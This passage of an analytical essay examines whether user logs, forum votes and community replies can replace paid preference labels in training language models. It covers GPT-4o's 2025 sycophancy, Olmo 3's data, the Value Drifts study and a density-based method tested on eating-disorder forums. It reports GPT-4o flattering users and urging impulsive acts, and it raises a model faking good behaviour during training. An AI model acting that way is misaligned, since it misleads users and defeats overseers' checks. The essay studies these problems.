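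The default version started from an existing reward model, but the correction also helped with ordinary Qwen and Llama models. These results are encouraging for the mathematics, but they do not show that the method works on real logs, where a user might copy an answer to correct or mock it.

Mouse movements may help reveal the preferences of users who neither click nor copy. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid crowd workers as they asked chatbots about topics of their choice. A predictor that used only the text identified which of two responses a worker preferred about 55% of the time, and adding the recordings raised this to 64%. But training the predictor required the workers' stated preferences, so the recordings supplemented preference labels here.

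### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has tried user feedback on a far larger scale. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model many people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

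The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, suppose an agreeable answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.6 points higher on user ratings. The honest answer wins by 0.4 points if the two signals count equally, but the agreeable answer wins by 0.2 points if user ratings count double.

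OpenAI's checks before the release missed the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which would all improve with more flattery if users liked being flattered.

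By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the behaviour, but not that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI offers only an "early assessment" that the changes may have combined to produce sycophancy. It published no comparison with a version trained without the new signal. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company already used these ratings to train its models, so the update may have changed how much the ratings counted or how training used them, rather than introducing them.

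The case also does not show that preference labels would have prevented the problem. OpenAI does not say what its primary reward signal was. If it came from annotators' comparisons, the case suggests that labels can restrain the effects of user feedback. If it came from another model that applied OpenAI's written rules, the case provides little evidence about labels. Users' side-by-side choices, which take the same form as preference labels, did not expose the fault.

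### What published recipes use instead

Open models give a clearer view of current training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes detailed recipes for Olmo 3, a family of language models, and Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project. Both use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores each response.

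DPO is the stage where one would expect to find human preference labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down Olmo 3's data for this stage:

| Comparisons | How the developers obtained them |
|---|---|
| 125,000 | A rule that decides in advance which response to prefer |
| 125,000 | GPT-4.1's judgements of responses from a pool of 23 open models |
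| 10,000 | Conversations of several turns, built from synthetic context or from a model talking to itself |

None of these sources requires an annotator to compare two responses. Olmo 3's recipe therefore largely replaces human preference labels at this stage, but with AI feedback and a rule rather than naturally occurring pairs. Some influence from the human feedback OpenAI used to train GPT-4.1 may also carry over to Olmo 3.

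The rule follows a principle called delta learning. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than how good either one is. Some responses were no longer useful as demonstrations, so the developers paired them with even worse ones and trained on the contrast. This suggests that old forum answers might still be useful as the better response in a pair, even when a model is too good to benefit from imitating them.

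*Olmo 3* uses preference training to improve capabilities such as reasoning beyond what SFT achieves, whereas earlier work mainly used it to bring models closer to human values and preferences. A recipe that does without human labels for improving capabilities may therefore still need them for values-laden behaviour.

The closest comparison between user conversations and AI feedback comes from Buening and colleagues, who applied their method to Olmo 3 7B before and after its DPO stage.

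| | AlpacaEval 2 | Instructions a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 34.3 | 80.2 |
| The same model, trained on user conversations | 35.2 | 80.6 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT and DPO | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| The same model, trained on user conversations | 51.8 | 80.4 |

Olmo's DPO stage raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 16.1 points, while training on user conversations raised it by about one. The difference is large, but the datasets were not evenly matched. Olmo's developers had about 260,000 comparisons, while Buening and colleagues had 14,000 conversations, with responses from older OpenAI models instead of Olmo. AlpacaEval 2's AI judge may also have favoured the model trained on AI feedback. Neither source made much difference to how well the model followed instructions that a program can check.

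AI feedback does not avoid sycophancy either. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final stage. Training only on GPT-4.1's comparisons produced less sycophancy than training only on the pairs chosen by the rule. So a model can become more sycophantic without any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, which is another reason to be careful about blaming those ratings for GPT-4o's behaviour.

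At least one company has also tested forum votes, but the WorldPM experiments used them only to supplement Alibaba's own preference data.

Closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI says that its supervised fine-tuning uses ideal responses written by people or existing models, and that its reward signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules and whether users like the response. It does not say which signals come from annotators, AI judges or automatic checks, or how it weights them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many preference labels it still buys, or whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and other signals have reduced that number.

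Companies also have better data on this question than anyone outside. The public experiments on chat logs depend mainly on LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which record conversations with models from around 2023. Liu and colleagues used a stronger model to write their new responses partly because they had no logs from newer models. A company can observe how users react to its current model, train on those reactions and see whether complaints become less frequent. In the accounts discussed here, no company has published a comparison between the results of such training and those from paid labels.

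## Tests on moral and social judgements

Software maintainers usually merge a bug fix because they think it works, so the record of merges also shows what they thought was good. Records of moral and social behaviour are a less reliable guide to what people think is good. Someone may send a cruel reply to a former friend, regret it the next morning and never delete it. The reply reflects a practised value, which shows in what people do or put up with, but it conflicts with an endorsed value, which the same person would defend on reflection. SFT on the exchange would train a model to produce the cruel reply. The same mismatch arises in groups through tolerance, as when a sneering comment stays on a forum because nobody bothers to report it.

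People also disagree about what is right. Suppose 60% of a forum's contributors would tell a friend about her husband's affair and 40% would not. A model that copies them perfectly would advise six in ten users to tell her and the rest to keep quiet, even if they all described the same situation. The model would be less consistent than almost any individual contributor, since most would give much the same advice every time.

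Some behaviour that developers want from an assistant hardly appears in human text. If a stranger on a forum asks how to read a partner's private messages, most readers who object will not reply. Suppose 95 of 100 readers think nobody should answer, and the other five post instructions. The archive then contains five answers and no refusals, so a model trained on it learns to answer. Votes would not help much, because they only rank the five answers against each other. Because of this gap, the LIMA researchers had to write 13 full or partial refusals themselves.

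### Verdicts on other people's conduct

The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole comes closer than most archives to recording what people endorse. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a user posts an account of a personal conflict and other users reply with standard acronyms. These can mean that the poster was in the wrong, that the poster was not, that everyone was, that nobody was, or that the commenter needs more information. The verdicts are natural data because commenters have their own reasons for giving them. They also state moral views openly, so researchers don't have to infer those views from behaviour.

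*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites a source dataset from the forum with over 7 million verdicts from 15 million top-level comments. It also describes Scruples, an earlier benchmark built from the forum, with 32,000 dilemmas and 625,000 judgements. The Scruples researchers found that people were often divided and that many moral and social norms had no definitive answer.

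Scruples has about 20 judgements per dilemma, which is enough to identify a near-consensus but not a narrow majority. If 60% of the forum's users would excuse a poster, about a quarter of random samples of 20 users would not have a majority for excusing the poster. Commenters can also read earlier verdicts before giving their own and may be swayed by them, which would make the 20 judgements even less informative.

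The verdicts also vary with who is asking. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* summarises another study, which found that male and older posters were more likely to get negative responses. Commenters could be prejudiced, or those posters could have described worse conduct, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone. Commenters also hear only one side of each conflict. Chatbots usually do too, so the forum is realistic practice in that respect, but a model that copied it would often condemn or excuse people it knew very little about.

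Two recent papers use the verdicts to test models instead of training them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) notes that language models train extensively on Reddit, including this forum, and might repeat verdicts from memory when tested. GPT-4o-mini retold each dilemma without the forum's typical language and structure, and was then asked three times whether the retelling came from the forum. It answered no all three times for only 7.2% of the posts. The model may have recognised a familiar kind of story and not the particular post. Even so, a developer who adds these verdicts at the SFT stage may be repeating data the model saw in pre-training.

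### Do labels only choose among values the model already knows?

A model that has read millions of moral judgements may already understand what people approve of, so training may only need to specify which values it should act on. In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, Hilton (2022) considers an extreme version of this idea, in which a model first learns everything about how people evaluate behaviour without any labels. It would then be trained on a very small amount of human data to treat the result of that evaluation as its objective. Hilton presents this as one of several considerations and does not claim that it settles how much data developers will need.

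A commenter on the post was more confident, expecting much of alignment to be achieved with unlabelled data, which would make labelled data "somewhat superfluous". The commenter suggested aiming for less than a few hundred hours of human feedback. The commenter admitted that this rested on intuition. Hilton shared the intuition that little data would be needed in the end, but pointed out that RLHF projects at the time had used thousands of hours.

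A calculation shows why so few labels might be enough. Suppose pre-training has given a model 1,000 distinct sets of values that it could act on, each equally likely to be right. Identifying the right one takes about ten yes-or-no answers, because each perfectly informative answer halves the number of candidates. If each answer is right only 75% of the time, it carries 0.19 bits of information instead of one, and the minimum rises to about 53 answers. This is still far fewer than the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit summary experiment.

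The calculation assumes that every question separates the candidates. If two sets of values lead to the same answers on all the labelled prompts, no number of labels on those prompts can distinguish them. Another commenter on Hilton's post made the more general objection that many different models can fit the same training data equally well, and that some of them will behave badly elsewhere.

Another objection is that understanding a value differs from acting on it. One commenter argued that a model that understands what its developers want, but has not yet been trained to pursue it, may already have some other goal. It could then use its understanding to fake good behaviour during training. Hilton also lists reasons to expect that more data will be needed. For example, models will take on harder and more specialised work, so a description of how they should behave may have to grow.

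Even if the view is right, it does not show that preference labels are needed to determine which of a model's known values it acts on. A small set of demonstrations could also do this, as could a large set that the developer collected for another purpose without considering values.

### Demonstrations and a model's stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how much each stage of training changes the positions a model takes on contested topics. They used four pre-trained models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on either WildChat's conversations or Alpaca's synthetic instructions and responses, and tested it repeatedly during fine-tuning.

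The test questions came from PRISM. The researchers removed purely factual prompts, such as a question about the current rate of immigration, and sorted the rest into 11 topics, with 50 questions on each. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these estimates over all the answers to get the model's stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and reported 92% agreement.

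SFT changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model came close to its peak after only 9% of the training. Training it on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.01 and of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the most common stance among each dataset's examples similar to the test questions, which was neutral in WildChat (72.3%) and supportive in Alpaca (67%). Developers use both datasets mainly to improve how models follow instructions, so they could change a model's political stances by accident.

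This is good evidence that demonstrations can set a model's stance, but these demonstrations did not arise naturally, because OpenAI's models wrote the responses to people's prompts in WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues think that WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to answer such questions in a neutral, refusing style. OpenAI had trained its chatbots on human feedback, so SFT may have passed on neutrality that preference labels had helped to create. People replying to each other about immigration would probably have taken sides more often.

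The researchers then trained the SFT models on comparisons, using three algorithms. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, used here with a KL penalty. SimPO is a relative of DPO that does not use the starting model and pushes the chosen response ahead of the rejected one by a fixed margin. Each table cell gives the changes in the probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition, in that order, after training on UltraFeedback.

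| Algorithm | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which is fair for DPO but understates the effects of the other methods. SimPO raised support on immigration by 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca did for the smaller Llama model, and it shifted stances on climate change even more. The safer conclusion is that ordinary preference training usually changed stances less than SFT on WildChat did.

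UltraFeedback also consists of AI feedback, so training on it doesn't test the effect of human labels. The second preference dataset, HH-RLHF, contains choices that annotators made for Anthropic. Stances on abortion stayed roughly level after training on that dataset too.

According to the researchers, this is because the chosen and rejected responses in both datasets mostly take the same position and tend to differ in length, tone or style. An annotator who picks the longer of two neutral answers about abortion reveals nothing about their own view of abortion, so a thousand such labels would not push the model toward a different stance. Such comparisons do not distinguish between the 1,000 sets of values in the calculation above.

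### Comparisons with a clear difference in values

To test that explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built comparisons that did differ in values. They took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets and had a large Qwen model write one response in favour of a position and one against it. They then made two versions of the data, one that always labelled the supporting response as chosen and one that always labelled it as rejected.

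The results depended heavily on the algorithm. When supporting responses were the chosen ones, the smaller Llama model's reported shift towards support on immigration was 0.53 under DPO, 0.15 under SimPO and zero under PPO. The researchers attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and stances moved more when they weakened it. When opposing responses were chosen, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, which did not become its dominant stance.

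The starting point probably matters because a KL penalty makes it harder for preference training to make rare responses common. With β = 1, a reward advantage of 2 raises the probability of a stance from 50% to 88%, but from 5% to only 28%. A developer who starts from unsuitable demonstrations may therefore need a weaker penalty or more decisive preference labels to undo their effect.

Forum archives might supply the missing contrast between responses, because two people's answers to a question about immigration probably differ more in position than two responses sampled from one model. But users' votes would determine which position counted as better, so the model would learn the politics of the forum's majority. *Value Drifts* did not test such pairs.

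In 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reported a similar pattern in commercial models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production versions, which had gone through all the later training stages. The two versions of each model scored similarly on a range of safety tests. The researchers had not expected this result and caution against applying it to other model families.

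This suggests that well-chosen demonstrations can teach much of the behaviour that people usually credit to later training. It is weaker evidence about natural pairs. A follow-up post discusses removing "rollouts" (responses sampled from a model) from Gemini's SFT data, so at least some of the demonstrations came from models, and earlier preference training may have shaped those demonstrations.

### Treating accepted replies as preferred replies

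Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, tried to teach models the norms of particular communities from ordinary posts. Their reasoning is that moderators remove some replies and readers ignore others, so the replies that survive and attract engagement show what the community accepts. If accepted replies to similar posts resemble each other, a new reply that resembles them should also be acceptable. The method works as follows:

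1. Use a language model to convert every post and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. For a new post, find the 150 existing posts with the closest embeddings, and collect the replies to them.
3. Score each candidate reply by how densely those existing replies cluster around it.
4. Treat the candidate with the higher score as chosen and the one with the lower score as rejected.
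5. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

The score in the third step is the logarithm of a density, which for a candidate x and k existing replies is proportional to

density(x) = (1/k) · Σ exp(−d(x, xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here d(x, xⱼ) is the distance between the candidate and the existing reply xⱼ, and σ sets how quickly an existing reply's influence fades with distance. An existing reply at distance σ adds 0.61 to the sum, and one at 3σ adds 0.01.

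Suppose someone asks a support group whether to stop taking a medicine. Four of the five nearest replies offer sympathy, and one tells the person to call a doctor first. A new sympathetic reply that is σ from each of the four and 3σ from the fifth has a density of 0.49. A new reply that recommends calling a doctor, and is σ from the one and 3σ from each of the four, has a density of 0.13. The method would train the model to prefer sympathy because that reply is more common. The method therefore assumes that, for each kind of post, people write better replies more often than worse ones.

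Gerard and Volkova first checked the scores against Stanford's Reddit comparisons. The existing replies included both the higher-voted and the lower-voted comments, with the votes hidden. The table shows how often each method picked the comment that voters preferred. "Whole forum" means density measured against 1,000 random replies from the forum. The last column shows the results for a supervised reward model that Stanford trained on preference data.

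| Forum | Whole forum | Similar posts | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| Baking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| Cooking | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| History | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| Change My View | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| Social science | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| Science fiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |

Comparing replies with those to similar posts worked better on every forum than comparing them with replies from the whole forum. This method averaged 64% accuracy without using any votes, while the supervised model averaged 72%. It therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the supervised model's improvement over guessing.

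However, the benchmark's labels are votes. The experiment shows that typical replies tend to get more votes than unusual ones, perhaps because they are better or perhaps because voters reward familiarity. If forum voters favoured a common piece of bad advice, the density method would score better for ranking it highly. The baselines also leave out the rule of choosing the longer comment, which matched some trained reward models in other experiments.

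The method did better where voters agreed more strongly. Across the forums, accuracy correlated at 0.48 with the preferred comment's lead in votes. Gerard and Volkova take this as evidence that density reflects a community's real preferences. The correlation also means that the signal is weaker where opinion is divided, as it usually is on moral and political questions. On Change My View, where people argue about their opinions, accuracy was 61%, compared with 72% for history.

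The researchers next used the density scores to train Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with DPO. On held-out comparisons, it recovered a substantial fraction of the accuracy of a model trained on the real votes. Density scores can therefore partly replace votes in training. This result does not show whether density scores or votes can replace annotators' judgements about values, and in WorldPM, additional votes had already stopped helping on matters of taste.

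### Eating-disorder forums

Gerard and Volkova mainly applied the density method to communities where collecting labels would be difficult or harmful. They used posts from eating-disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and Russian-language posts on the social network VK that documented a conflict. Clinical experts helped select the eating-disorder data. For each community, the researchers compared the method with the original Pythia model, SFT on that community's text, and a model given example replies in its prompt.

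| Community | Preferred to original model | Preferred to model with examples | Preferred to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict posts, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

Most of the improvement over the original model came from simply training on the community's text. The further gain over SFT was consistent but small. For Reddit, it barely exceeded the 3.1-point margin of error, although the paper's text gives a higher figure (58.8%) than its results table.

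Three commercial language models judged the replies on only two criteria: relevance to the post and the community's norms, and authenticity, meaning whether a reply sounded like the community. Three human experts per community applied the same criteria to a sample of 200 examples, and the models agreed with the experts' majority 78% of the time. Neither the models nor the experts judged whether a reply was medically safe or likely to help someone recover, so a model could give dangerous advice and still win if it sounded like the community.

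The replies a community accepts can be helpful or harmful. A recovery forum may accept patient, practical encouragement, and a model that learned from it could be kinder and more useful than a general assistant. In one of the paper's examples, the density-trained model acknowledges the progress of someone about to binge and suggests that they pause and breathe. But if members of another group praised each other for eating less, replies that encouraged starvation would be common and the method would score them highly, so a model well aligned with the group would endanger its members.

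The method can also fail when the community's own replies are sensible. In another example, a member of an eating-disorder forum argues that semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, is not necessarily unsafe when it comes from pharmacies that mix their own. A real reply, apparently from a doctor, warns that nobody can guarantee the safety of these versions. Neither of the model's two candidate replies resembled it. One claimed to be from a pharmacist and repeated the point about a shortage as a question, while the other ignored the subject and described the keto diet. The density score favoured the keto reply. DPO needs a winner in every pair, so it would have trained the model towards that reply, even though it was irrelevant and about dieting.

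Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that acceptance is not endorsement or consent, and that it reflects whoever has power in a community, not the members who read silently or have left. They consider the method unsuitable as a general way of aligning models. They say that explicit human supervision remains necessary for communities that are small, polarised, changing quickly or governed by harmful norms.

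Filtering out harmful replies before training might preserve the useful norms, but someone would have to decide which replies are harmful, which is a form of labelling. Filtering may also not work well. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing examples of unwanted traits from SFT data often has surprisingly little effect. The traits studied in Gemini included negative emotion and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Those data came from models, so filtering might work better on forum text, but a developer would have to check the trained model as well as the cleaned dataset.

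### Do preference labels escape these objections?

The objection that people do not always endorse what they do applies less to preference labels. An annotator can choose a calm reply over a cruel one even if she would have sent the cruel one herself during a heated argument. Her label records her judgement, whereas an archive would record only her behaviour. Forum verdicts also record judgements, so the objection is strongest against ordinary conversations and accepted replies, and weaker against natural records of explicit judgements.

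Annotators asked for a judgement may not give a considered one. They may form their answers on the spot, or favour responses that flatter them, as some ChatGPT users perhaps did before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update. Those who follow a company's written instructions may record the company's values instead of their own. A label is usually better evidence of endorsement than the fact that nobody reported a comment, but a developer still has to show that a particular set of labels reflects stable views.

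Disagreement is as much a problem for labels as for natural data, and preference training can hide it. Suppose annotators prefer one of two positions 60% of the time, and the starting model gives each position equally often. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the 60% into a reward advantage of 0.41. The trained model then gives the majority position 60% of the time with β = 1, but 98% of the time with β = 0.1. SFT on the same people's written answers would have kept the split at 60 to 40.

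Neither result is obviously right. It is hard to defend an assistant that gives people in the same situation different advice at random, or one that presents a narrow majority's view as settled. The assistant could instead describe both positions, but a developer has to decide that it should. Counting more votes or labels for the two positions would not lead to that decision. Labels can, however, show who disagreed if the developer records it, and the developer can then choose deliberately whose judgement should count on which questions.

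The absence of refusals is mostly a problem with natural data. A developer can have a model write both a refusal and an answer, then ask annotators which is better, so the 95 readers who would have stayed silent on a forum can register their objection. Labels help only if a refusal is among the responses. Similarly, annotators cannot show that they want a religious reply if every response is secular. Developers can also have people write refusals, as the LIMA researchers did. The lack of refusals in natural data is therefore a reason to collect new data, but not necessarily preference labels.

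Natural records are also easier for outsiders to corrupt than paid annotations. Anyone who can organise votes or post in large numbers can change what a community appears to accept, and Gerard and Volkova warn that this would poison the learned preferences. Paid annotation has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Hilton notes that projects that need a lot of data must delegate the work and then guard against people who introduce errors on purpose. But a company can check its annotators' work and dismiss them, which it cannot do with the users of a public forum.

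It is less clear that labels are better when it comes to consent. Annotators know they are helping to train a model, whereas people on an eating-disorder forum were writing to each other. But asking those people to rank replies about bingeing could distress them again, and asking outsiders to do it risks misrepresenting what the community needs. Gerard and Volkova chose existing posts partly for these reasons. They still recommend consulting the people concerned before anyone deploys a model trained on a mental health forum.
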